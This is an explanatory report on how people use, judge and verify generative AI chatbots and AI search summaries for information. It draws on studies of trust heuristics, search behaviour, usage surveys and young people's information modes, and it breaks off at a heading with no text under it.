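# Generative AI as an information tool: how people use it, judge it and check it

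## How people judged online information before generative AI, and what the new tools produce

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing material. Most people encounter it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which they question in conversation, or through an AI search summary, which is an AI-written answer that Google and other search engines place on the results page. They also come across synthetic media, which is text, images, audio or video that someone made or substantially altered with generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025, *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Those users had already spent years judging websites, search results and social media posts, and researchers had studied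 how they did it for much of that time.

### Ranking as a sign of quality

A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and many users rely on the ranking to decide which to open. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of American college students as they worked through ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions under those links were less relevant to the task. Students given the reordered lists did worse, although they examined the results more closely.

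Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. Position still affected where the students looked, but relevance now influenced their clicks more than position did. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks when it was shown at the top and about 50% when it was shown at the bottom. This bias was weaker than in 2007 but not trivial. Most of the students were taking library and information courses, so they may have been better searchers than most people.

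Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) watched 102 first-year students at one American university look things up, from the map of a historical voyage to emergency contraception. More than a quarter said they had picked a site because the search engine listed it first. When a researcher asked one student what site she was on, she said she didn't know and that it was the first thing that had come up. Only 10% remarked on a site's author or the author's credentials, and the screen recordings show that none of them checked these. Yet in a survey, the same students had said that they "sometimes" or "often" check who the author is. The survey question concerned schoolwork and the tasks were everyday ones, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to be wary of what people report about their own checking.

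Brand names mattered too. Nearly all the students (98%) mentioned one while they worked, and over a third used a search engine's name as a verb.

Lurie and Mustafaraj's *Investigating the Effects of Google's Search Engine Result Page* describes a comparison in which students spent too long on the page in front of them, while professional fact-checkers left it and searched for other sources. Researchers use the term "lateral reading" for judging a page by what others say about it, and educators have since tried to teach this skill.

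### Shortcuts for deciding what to believe

Nobody can investigate every page they open, so people fall back on trust heuristics, quick rules for deciding what to believe. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, identified six that people apply to websites. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, explain them as follows:

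- Reputation: people favour a source whose name they recognise over an unfamiliar one.
- Endorsement: they believe what others believe, whether those others are friends or a crowd of anonymous reviewers.
- Consistency: they accept a piece of information once a separate source agrees with it, and stop looking.
- Self-confirmation: they find information credible when it fits what they already think, however well or badly someone has argued it.
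- Expectancy violation: they reject a site that surprises them unpleasantly, with spelling mistakes, say, or a request for more personal data than it needs.
- Persuasive intent: they distrust anything that looks like an attempt to sell.

A website's appearance strongly affects how credible people find it. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) cites an early survey of more than 2,500 people in which nearly half of the comments on a website's credibility mentioned its visual design.

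People combine these shortcuts with careful thought. In a survey of 3,991 American adults that Metzger and Flanagin describe, people reported both double-checking facts and going with their gut. They make more effort when the stakes are high and when they know the subject, and less for casual searches such as looking up a band. Later researchers call a person's purpose and mood online their "information mode". The shortcuts are also reasonable. A well-known name has usually earned its reputation over time, and Metzger and Flanagin point to evidence that simple rules can do as well as detailed analysis. The shortcuts work as long as the cue correlates with quality. Polish becomes a very weak sign of quality once anyone can easily produce a polished page.

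Sundar was interested in cues that come from the technology itself. He described a machine heuristic, the assumption that if a machine made the selection, it must be objective and free of ideological bias. He drew it from an experiment in which people read identical news stories but were told different things about who had chosen them. They rated the stories higher when they believed a computer had chosen them than when they believed news editors had, and liked them best when they thought other users had. Sundar attributed that last result to a bandwagon heuristic. He also described a realism heuristic, the feeling that pictures cannot lie, which leads people to trust what they see over what they read.

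The machine heuristic has lasted. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports a seven-item scale for measuring it, based on three surveys of 1,129 people in total. The labels people gave machines included positive ones, such as "expert", "efficient" and "fair", and negative ones, such as "rigid" and "superfluous". In an experiment with 291 American adults, *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the more an interface triggered the favourable version of the heuristic, the more people trusted the fact-checker behind it.

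It is less clear how well the idea fits chatbots. Sundar expected a human-like interface to replace the impression of mechanical objectivity with a sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody. A chatbot offers both cues, since it is plainly a machine and also converses.

### Cognitive authority

People learn much of what they know second-hand. Patrick Wilson, a scholar of library and information science, built a theory on that fact in his 1983 book *Second-Hand Knowledge*. *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2009) describes its main idea, cognitive authority, as the influence a person or source has on what someone else thinks. Wilson contrasted this with administrative authority, the power to give orders. Cognitive authority is a relationship, so an expert whom nobody recognises has none. It varies in degree and by subject, so a person may defer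 to a doctor on medicine but not on tax.

People consult a source about things they don't know, so they can rarely check its accuracy directly. Wilson held that they use indirect tests. They ask whether they trust the author, and whether the publisher, journal or sponsoring body has a good reputation. They consider the type of text, since people trust a dictionary even when they don't know who compiled it. They also ask whether the content sounds plausible, which they can judge after a sentence or two.

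Readers learn little from applying these tests to an AI-written answer. It has no author in the ordinary sense, and the company behind it has not reviewed what the reader sees. Readers can still consider the type of text and its plausibility, but the answer often resembles a reference work, and fluent prose on an unfamiliar subject nearly always sounds plausible.

### Information sensibility

Most of the research above is based on the idea of one person entering a question in a search box and evaluating a page. Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues (2023), in *Practicing Information Sensibility*, started with much the same idea but abandoned it. In spring 2022 they studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24, members of Gen Z (people born between 1997 and 2012). They interviewed participants in pairs with a friend, sibling or partner, had them keep a diary for a week, and then interviewed them alone.

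These young people mostly came across information in their feeds instead of searching for it. They wanted to know whether it was true, what people like them thought of it, and whether they would look foolish for repeating it. Hassoun and colleagues call this information sensibility, a "socially-informed awareness of the value of information encountered online".

Participants in a study by Hassoun and colleagues checked online information by reading the comments. One did this to verify a video, reasoning that if something is fake, somebody usually knows. The researchers call this "crowdsourcing credibility" and treat it as a form of lateral reading with social aims. Two teenagers looking into a rumour that the singer Katy Perry had killed a nun found no major news story that settled it, so they turned to TikTok and decided that if her fans hadn't mentioned it, it wasn't true. Participants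 also valued first-hand experience over credentials. One relied on a Reddit video of street interviews in Russia without knowing who the reporter was.

Many participants trusted a particular person, such as an influencer or an uncle, to have done the research for them, which the study calls "surrogate thinking". They also stopped looking once they had enough for their purpose. One woman, who searched for news mainly to win arguments with her father, stopped as soon as she had a fact she could send him. Throughout, participants judged information quickly by its convenience, whether it felt right aesthetically, and whether its tone was calm or upsetting.

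The study is better at showing how such judgements happen than how common they are. Its sample of 35 people was small and not representative, and by design nearly half of them used alternative platforms such as 4chan or Gab. Interviewing friends together may also have made the social side more prominent, although the diaries and solo interviews partly offset this. Most of the researchers worked for Google or its unit Jigsaw. Their claim that belonging is often the main motive for engaging with information is a strong one to base on so few people. They also hypothesise that "good enough" reasoning is a feature of the period rather than the generation, in which case older adults do it too.

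### How a chatbot produces an answer

The part of a chatbot that produces text is a language model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of writing. Given a string of words, it calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Carson and colleagues use the example "The sun rises in the …". The model will usually continue with "east", but it may produce "morning" because the software includes a little random variation. Developers also train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is why it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it.

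Without a web search, the model does not look anything up. Training leaves it with a mathematical summary of the texts rather than copies of them, so its sentences do not come from particular documents. It produces a likely continuation, which is often true. When the continuation is false or invented but presented as fact, it is called a hallucination. For example, Google's early chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken such pictures in 2004, and the telescope launched in 2021. A model can also hallucinate references, because citations have a regular form that it can fill in with a believable author and title for a paper that does not exist.

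Many chatbots can now also search the web before they answer, and AI search summaries work similarly. The software turns the question into one or more search queries, retrieves pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates an answer, which can use those passages, and the software attaches links. Searching helps with questions about recent events, and the links give the user something to check.

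Giving a model access to search does not guarantee that its answer is true, or even that it matches its sources. The search may return a page that is wrong, out of date or meant as a joke. The model may merge two pages about different things, drop a qualification, or fill a gap with a pattern from its training. The link beside a sentence can then lead to a real, relevant page that does not support the sentence, which is harder to spot than an invented reference. How often these errors occur depends heavily on the system and the question.

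The larger change for users may be that the tool now gathers and sifts sources for them. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, compare typing "headache remedies" into Google with asking a chatbot how to get rid of a headache. The search returns many possible sources for the user to sort through, while the chatbot gives a readable answer and invites a follow-up about migraines. Orchard and Lodoen argue, without measuring it, that people learn to tell good sources from bad by gathering and sifting them, so users who skip this work lose the practice. However, the students whom Hargittai and colleagues watched already did little sifting.

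### Answers people ask for and media they come across

Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that a machine wrote the reply, and has to judge whether it is correct. Someone who scrolls past a video of a politician may not know that software made it, so they have to ask whether it is real before asking what it proves. Even real content can mislead, as when a genuine photograph has a false caption. An accurate article can also have an AI-generated illustration. AI search summaries fall somewhere between the chatbot reply and the video, because the person asked a question but may have expected the search engine to return a list of links.

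### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to accept and act on information without checking it. Trustworthiness is how far the information or its source deserves that trust. Metzger and Flanagin, like others in their field, use "trustworthiness" for an impression in the receiver's mind. Here it means a quality of the source, which people can overlook or wrongly assume is there.

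Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the output is, is a better goal than simply more trust. Carson and colleagues mention lawyers who used AI to write court documents and filed them full of citations to cases that did not exist. This is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. A person who dismisses every AI answer makes the opposite mistake and rejects the correct ones too. With calibrated trust, the lawyers might have let the chatbot draft the argument and then looked up every case before filing.

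## How people choose between chatbots, search engines and other sources

People who open a chatbot have chosen AI as a source. Those who see an AI summary above their search results may only have wanted the links, so researchers have to count the two uses separately in a survey to show what people prefer.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, gives figures for both in its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). It commissioned a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. According to fg-zettelkasten's online notes on the report, also titled *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people per country online between 14 August and 28 September 2026. YouGov used quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning rather than a random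 sample, and the researchers do not treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful. They measure trends using only Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, the six countries in *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents in the six countries use a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every week, up from 34% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Getting information is the most common purpose. In the previous week, 38% had used AI for it, compared with 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. They used it to research a topic (24%), seek advice (20%) and ask factual questions (18%).

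AI answers reach more people by default. In the same week, 57% saw or used an AI-generated answer on a search page. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US adults said they come across these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. In total, 77% said they see them at least sometimes, and another 9% weren't sure how often they did. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. People can only report the summaries they recognise, so the true figures may be higher.

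### Why people ask a chatbot

When the Reuters Institute asked people why they use AI, 64% said it gives them faster and easier answers, and 56% said they can interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Simon concludes that trust is not central to why people use these tools, although most of those who use them for information trust the answers.

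The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that people who trust chatbots for news are several times more likely to use them for it, and that countries with more trust have more users. This is compatible with people choosing chatbots for their speed. People may choose a chatbot because it is fast if they think it is good enough, but they are unlikely to ask it about the news if they think it makes things up. People may also come to trust a tool because they use it.

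"Faster and easier" can describe quite different experiences. *Push me, pull you* (Shah, Makri and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 chatbot users aged 22 to 60. Seven described a past episode that had shaped how they used chatbots, and the other thirteen looked into controversial topics while the researchers watched. The study borrows its framework from migration research, in which some factors push people out of one place and others pull them towards another.

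People turned away from search engines when their questions were too specific to their own situation to put into keywords. One participant, who was going to be a mother without having been pregnant, wanted to know whether she could breastfeed given her age and illnesses, and could not find a way to ask Google. Another, who held a US student visa, wanted to use cryptocurrency to send money for their education from an Indian bank account, but no article covered that exact situation.

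Others were unhappy with people or official sources. A participant who had asked a doctor about glaucoma wanted a fuller explanation, but feared seeming stupid and wasting the doctor's time. With ChatGPT, the participant could ask the same question repeatedly without annoying anyone. The prospective mother and her partner also needed to know their parental rights in Italy and Poland. She found the Italian government's website incomplete and preferred ChatGPT's mixture of government pages, forums and users' comments. One participant, who believed that a "deep state" controls the government and the internet, regarded chatbots as neutral.

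Some people wanted a calmer answer. One participant interested in psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, found warnings and conspiracy theories on Google, including a story about someone walking off a cliff. The chatbot's answer was less alarming, but the participant admitted not asking it about extreme cases, which may partly explain the difference.

All 20 participants already used chatbots, and 12 came from the researchers' own networks. Their accounts explain why someone might switch to a chatbot, but cannot show how many people do or why others stay with a doctor or an official website.

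### Which questions go where

Usage logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. OpenAI published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, when the service had about 700 million weekly users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI sorted the conversations into asking for information or advice, doing a task such as writing, and expressing, which covered everything else. Asking was the most common, and work accounted for only 27% of use. OpenAI released only summary statistics, so outside researchers could not examine what the categories contained.

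Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore collected conversations themselves, paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from between December 2022 and February 2026. Asking was again the most common use in every country. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations, and work and coursework made up roughly a fifth each. The participants came from a website for paid online micro-work, and many were students, so office workers would probably use ChatGPT more for work.

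Among 449 longer-term users, the share of expressing in their conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between each person's first three active months and their last three, while the share of asking fell by 10.6 points. The researchers defined expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, a narrower definition than OpenAI's.

One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. Another asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. Part of the fall in asking may therefore be a change in how people ask, rather than a move from seeking information to seeking companionship. They give the chatbot the background that Shah's participants could not fit into a search box.

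*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of users' conversations, found that people started with a narrow set of topics and gradually added more sensitive ones, including health and mental health.

Search engines keep an advantage when someone needs a particular website. A chatbot can explain a mortgage or draft a complaint, but a person who wants to watch a video or join a discussion still has to visit the site that hosts it. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found some evidence of this division in the browsing records of American households. They could not see what people asked, so they looked at the other sites each household visited within fifteen minutes of using ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT sessions were more likely than Google searches to occur close to visits to reference sites and online tools, and less likely to occur close to visits to news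 or gaming sites.

Social media serves a different purpose. The young people whom Hassoun and colleagues interviewed read comments to find out what people like them thought, and valued first-hand experience. A chatbot can summarise opinions, but it has no first-hand experience of, for example, a restaurant.

People still get most of their news from sources other than chatbots. In a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, used for the 2026 Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), 10% used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults in Pew's August survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did.

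People who use chatbots for news often want help with a story they have already seen. In the Reuters Institute's chapter, 42% of them ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries, 30% want the news made easier to understand, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. When asked why they use chatbots for news, 42% say they want more depth or explanation and 39% say AI is faster, while only 24% say a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. Heavy news consumers are also more likely to use chatbots for news, with 18% of the most intensive consumers doing so compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. For now, chatbots seem to add to many people's news habits more than they replace them.

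### Differences between countries and age groups

Worldwide, 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use grew fastest over the past year among people aged 25 to 34. In the donated ChatGPT histories, users aged 18 to 25 asked more about education and programming, while those over 35 asked more about money, careers and civic matters. Most of these differences in topic were too uncertain to generalise from, but they fit what people of those ages are usually doing.

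Younger people use other sources as well as search. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, which reports a 2026 YouGov study of Great Britain, describes Gen Z and Millennials as the most frequent searchers. They also use AI assistants, social media, video platforms and online communities more than older people do.

Chatbot use for news grew largely in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms. Asking follow-up questions is the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked what people do with chatbots. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators, people most often use chatbots just to get the news. Canadians and Britons most often ask for summaries, and Austrians for simpler explanations.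 Asking about a source's reliability ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have low press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

Local needs show up more clearly in the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. They let software group each country's conversations by similarity instead of using OpenAI's fixed categories:

- In India and Brazil, health and wellness was the largest group.
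- Pakistan's largest was translation between Urdu and English.
- Current affairs came second in Nigeria.
- Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in the other two countries.

OpenAI's "practical guidance" category does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, so global figures hide these differences. Some of the contrast between countries may also reflect who took part in each one. The median age was 24 in Pakistan and 32 in Brazil, and about three-quarters of the Indian and Pakistani participants were men.

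### Search and chat side by side

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) watched people as they chose between web search and an AI chat, which surveys and logs seldom show. They gave 22 people, recruited mainly through a German university, a screen with web search on the left and the chat on the right. The chat ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and did not link to sources. Participants thought aloud as they worked on four yes-or-no health questions. Before and after each task, they gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment.

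| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Search only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 73% |

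The researchers identified 78 tactics, most of them familiar from earlier studies of web search. Several participants typed keywords into the search engine and full questions into the chat. With search, they broke a problem into parts, for example looking up "traction" before asking whether it worked, and reworded queries that failed. They did both less often with the chat because it usually covered the parts in one reply.

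Eight participants switched from search to chat, twelve times in all, because they were not finding what they wanted. Participants tended not to leave the chat for that reason, since it always produced something that answered the question. When they switched from chat to search, they mostly wanted to check the answer. One participant returned to the chat because "reading everything seems too much".

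People started out more confident on tasks where they used only the chat (3.47 on average) than on tasks where they used both tools (2.2). Whether their first answer was right made no such difference. So people may be most willing to rely on a chatbot alone when they already feel they know the answer. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the statistical test treated the 88 tasks as independent, although each person did four, and the questions people felt surest about were also the ones they found easiest to settle.

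In an earlier study, from 2023, Capra and Arguello saw students use AI chat for unfamiliar topics. The tasks in that study were more open-ended, and someone who knows little about a subject may want an overview more than a verdict. Capra and Arguello also noticed what they called "trust transference", in which students accepted new facts in an answer because they appeared alongside facts the students already knew. Recognising a fact is some evidence that an answer is sound, but a language model can put a correct statement next to an invented one in the same style. Mayerhofer and colleagues did not test trust transference, but it would help to explain why people who felt they knew something about a topic were content with the chat alone.

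Participants did about equally well with either tool alone, answering correctly on 77% of search-only tasks and 76% of chat-only tasks. They were right on only 47% of the tasks where they used both, but 29 of those 45 tasks were the antioxidant and traction questions, which most people got wrong whichever tool they used. A possible reason, shown in the table, is that most people answered "yes" to all four questions after searching, which was right for sealants and melatonin but wrong for the other two.

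People's confidence rose on every question. Whether they used a checking tactic had almost no correlation with whether they got the answer right. When people used chat alone, only one checked its claim, by asking the chat which studies supported it, and that person then reached the correct answer.

### Does AI replace search?

People who use AI for information told the Reuters Institute that they have cut back on search engines more than on news. But few seem to have stopped using search engines altogether. In the YouGov study of Great Britain, 85% of people who look for information online had used a search engine in the past 30 days, and almost a third had used an AI assistant or chatbot.

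Shi and colleagues tested the claim against records of behaviour on American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They compared households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that would start later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household took up ChatGPT, then fell. After 20 to 30 weeks, the drop was about 39% of the earlier average. ChatGPT's answers may give people new things to look up at first, and later replace some of their searches.

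That result supports the idea that ChatGPT replaces conventional search, but households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone might start during a busy spell of coursework and search less once it ends. To avoid this problem, Shi and colleagues studied a change that OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account then used it more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall compared with those of households that had used Google's Gemini.

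The change varied with how much households had searched before. Lighter searchers cut their weekly searches by 3.71, or about 36%. Heavier searchers showed no clear change, although their ChatGPT use grew by a similar amount. The lighter searchers had more often been looking for online tools or shops' own websites, while the heavier ones had more often been trying to reach social media or adult sites. A chatbot can replace some product research, but it is less useful to someone who is searching only to reach a site such as Reddit.

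The records leave out phones, which is a large gap. They show ChatGPT reaching no more than about 8% of households a month, yet 22% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey said they used it every week. The records also show Google reaching only about 49% of the same households, which is surely too low. Some of the searches that disappeared from the desktop may have moved to phones. The data end in July 2025, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since.

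By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only requests that made ChatGPT search the web. This comparison still separates AI from search too sharply, because it counts a Google query as a conventional search even when the person reads only the AI summary at the top.

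## How habits from search and social media carry over to AI answers

In *New contexts, old heuristics*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to young people's search and social media habits when generative AI arrived. They followed 52 people aged 18 to 24 between May and July 2023, half in Bangalore and half in and around New York. Some of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and most of the others for Gemic, a research consultancy.

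People often judge a post within seconds and struggle to explain the judgement later, so the researchers wanted to observe these judgements as people made them. First, 130 people kept a diary of what they had found trustworthy or untrustworthy online, with screenshots and reasons. The team then visited the 52 participants where they lived, watched how they used their phones, and interviewed them. In remote follow-up interviews, the researchers checked their early conclusions with the participants.

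### Seven information modes

Hassoun and colleagues argued that young people care about the social value of information as well as its truth, which they called information sensibility. Xu and colleagues later studied when truth matters to young people. They found that participants reacted to content by how it felt. Light content was entertaining or soothing, while heavy content was boring or upsetting. Participants also felt that some content concerned only themselves, while other content, such as news of a war, made them feel they had to do something about it.

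From these reactions the researchers worked out seven information modes, meaning the purposes and moods in which someone is online:

| Mode | What the person wants | How they decide what to believe | What they used AI for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timepass | To relieve boredom and feel good | They don't, since entertainment needn't be true | Fun, novel content |
| Lifestyle aspiration | To improve themselves | They trust people who resemble them, or try the tip | Plans and advice to try out |
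| Bonding over content | To belong to an online community | They trust what fellow members share | Fun content to share |
| Getting stuff done | To finish a tedious task fast | They ask whether it is good enough for the task | Productivity tasks |
| Keeping up with the times | To stay informed and feel like a good citizen | They read headlines from sources they vetted once | Summaries of important issues |
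| Prepping for debate | To avoid looking ignorant | They want both sides, several sources and names others respect | Quick takes and links to start from |
| Making big life decisions | To choose well about money or love, for example | They trust ordinary people's experience and their own gut reaction | "Unbiased" information |

"Timepass" is an Indian expression for whiling away the time. The researchers started from Indian experience and found that the idea also fitted New York. Participants in both cities spent most of their time online this way, and saw no reason to check anything while doing so. When they had a task to finish, checking slowed them down. One American student said it didn't matter how she got there as long as she understood the material, especially for "stupid assignments". Participants found news heavy, so they kept their visits to it short. A 24-year-old in New York,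 whom the paper calls Talia, said she kept scrolling if she wasn't in the mood for something serious.

Xu and colleagues report that participants vetted a source's expertise, reputation and objectivity in only two modes, but the paper is inconsistent about which two. The findings list keeping up with the times and prepping for debate, while the discussion lists prepping for debate and making big life decisions. The evidence is therefore firmest for debate, where people had a social reason to be careful. Neil, an American student, said his classes opened with several minutes of talk about current events, and that a relevant remark could make a student look knowledgeable.

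People also switched modes quickly and carried the relaxed attitude of timepass into the next mode. Safia, a 24-year-old in India, watched videos by the influencer Andrew Tate for entertainment and at first disagreed with him. Over time she came to share his views on traditional femininity and wore dresses more often. This is one case, and other things may have changed her mind, but it shows why watching only for fun is weak protection against being persuaded.

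The seven modes are a useful description, but nobody has yet shown that there are seven. The researchers estimated the time people spent in each mode from screenshots of app use, observation, written exercises and what participants remembered, and they call for quantitative work to test the scheme. Their conclusion that literacy training should suit the mode someone is in depends on that work.

### Hearing both sides, trying things out and trusting common sense

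Across these modes, Xu and colleagues noticed three trust heuristics that earlier research had not described.

The researchers call one of these habits "two-sideism". Many participants thought every source was biased, so they looked for someone who presented both sides of an issue, or picked two opposed sources and made up their own minds. Tom, an American, read people he called anti-West radicals to offset what he saw as the pro-American views of *The New York Times*. This habit can expose people to arguments they would otherwise miss, but it works badly when the evidence is mostly on one side, as it is on vaccination, because hearing both sides makes them look equally well supported. Chatbots make the habit easy, since anyone can ask one for the arguments for and against any claim.

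Participants also tested claims on themselves, which the paper calls "testing to trust". They tried diets and exercise routines they had found online straight away, because they felt they would learn faster from their own bodies than from research. This works for finding out whether they enjoy a routine, but a week of feeling better doesn't show that a diet caused it, and some harms take much longer to appear. Participants also tried plans from AI before looking at any other source.

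Most participants also relied on what the researchers call "innate common sense". They believed that their knowledge and familiarity with technology protected them from false information, even if they admitted to having been fooled before. Neil thought an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump running from police in New York was real. He knew, correctly, that Trump was in the city and facing criminal proceedings in the state, which made the fake more convincing to him.

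### What participants thought the chatbot was doing

Nearly everyone in the study was already using AI, mostly ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard. In Bangalore many saw it as a way to get ahead, while in New York more feared falling behind. Participants in both cities knew it made mistakes. Chana, a student in India, pasted questions from a five-minute quiz into ChatGPT and got six out of ten right. She thought this was a bad score but kept using ChatGPT, because Google would have given her "random stuff" instead of answers.

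Many participants thought of the chatbot as a better search engine that scanned the internet and returned the top result. A top Google result has at least been published by somebody and ranked above other pages. ChatGPT 3.5 did not search the web, so its answers were not picked from ranked pages and might not have matched any existing page.

Others treated the answer as a measure of public opinion, or what Xu and colleagues call a "social thermometer". They assumed that the chatbot had read the comments they would usually read themselves and summarised everyone's views as a consensus. But a chatbot does not count how many people hold each view. People who write a lot about a subject supply more of its training text than the many who never post their opinions, and the wording of the question can also bias the answer. A single answer can also hide disagreement that readers would see in a comment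 thread.

Participants often began by testing the tool on something they knew. Shanvi, a physiotherapist in India, first asked ChatGPT about physiotherapy. An expert can spot errors that others would miss, so this is a good test of how the chatbot handles physiotherapy. But people who were satisfied with the answer then made the mistake of quickly concluding that the tool would be reliable on subjects they knew less about. A single question is also a very easy test, since a chatbot that got four in ten such questions wrong would still pass six times out of ten.

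Many participants then tried to make the chatbot fail by giving it something harder. Neil took a college test using only ChatGPT's answers and scored 70%, then used his own notes the second time and scored 90%. Others asked for racist jokes to find its limits. Xu and colleagues think that beating the chatbot made people feel in control of it and therefore less careful. When participants noticed an error, they often blamed the way they had asked the question.

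They also valued AI because it didn't judge them. Ismael, a 24-year-old American, used it to learn financial terms such as "liquidity pool" that his wealthier peers used casually. Neil asked ChatGPT for advice about a long-distance relationship instead of talking to his girlfriend. The Indian participants liked the confidentiality, and the Americans liked that a chatbot couldn't "cancel" them. The lack of judgment helps people like Ismael, who might not have asked otherwise, but it is a poor reason to believe the answers, which can still be biased. The chats aren't fully confidential either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could collect users' complete ChatGPT histories only because the service had kept them.

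All four of these ideas could have misled Talia, who used Bard to find case studies for her job. She told the researchers that it was only a starting point. Yet when Bard offered a case study she had never heard of, she doubted her own knowledge and did not suspect an invention. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the case was real, but suppose that it wasn't:

- If Google had listed an unfamiliar case study, there would have been a page about it, and the likeliest explanation would have been a gap in her knowledge. A language model can invent a case study as easily as it invents a reference, so with a chatbot an unfamiliar name is a reason to check.
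- She might have assumed that Bard chose this case because many people in her field discuss it. Possibly nobody ever had.
- A trial question about a famous case would probably have gone well, because so much has been written about famous cases. It would have told her little about obscure ones.
- Asking a colleague might have been embarrassing, but the colleague could have said that they hadn't heard of it either.

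Searching for the name would probably have settled the matter within a minute.

### Which mistakes remain now that chatbots search the web

The study is a self-described snapshot of the first months of mass use. Many chatbots now search the web, so a person who imagines one scanning websites and summarising them is partly right. If Talia asked her question now, the answer might well include a link.

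Many people think AI looks up its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports a US survey that asked what AI does when someone asks it a question. Only 28% chose the answer the survey counted as correct, that AI guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database, so using the tools does not seem to teach people how they work. The survey's correct answer is incomplete for chatbots that search the web, and some people who chose the database may have been thinking of web search. But even a chatbot that searches writes a new answer rather than retrieving an exact one.

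People still make several of the mistakes they made in 2023. One is to assume that the chatbot has searched the web, when it can also answer from its training alone. Another is to treat the answer as though it were the linked page. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, an organisation that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with regular chatbot users in India and the United States. Interviewees tended to take links as proof of accuracy, and one American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". In an experiment described in Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT with web links, and only about one in four clicked any of them.

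Some people also still see AI as a neutral summary of what everyone thinks. An Indian interviewee told CNTI that chatbots were "nothing but a library", and others believed that drawing on several sources made the answer neutral. But a search may retrieve only a handful of pages, too few to show what everyone thinks. Some interviewees still test a chatbot themselves before deciding whether to use it. Even when the chatbot can search, good results on one topic don't guarantee good results on another, because it may find good pages on physiotherapy but poor ones on tax.

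### How people adapt their habits

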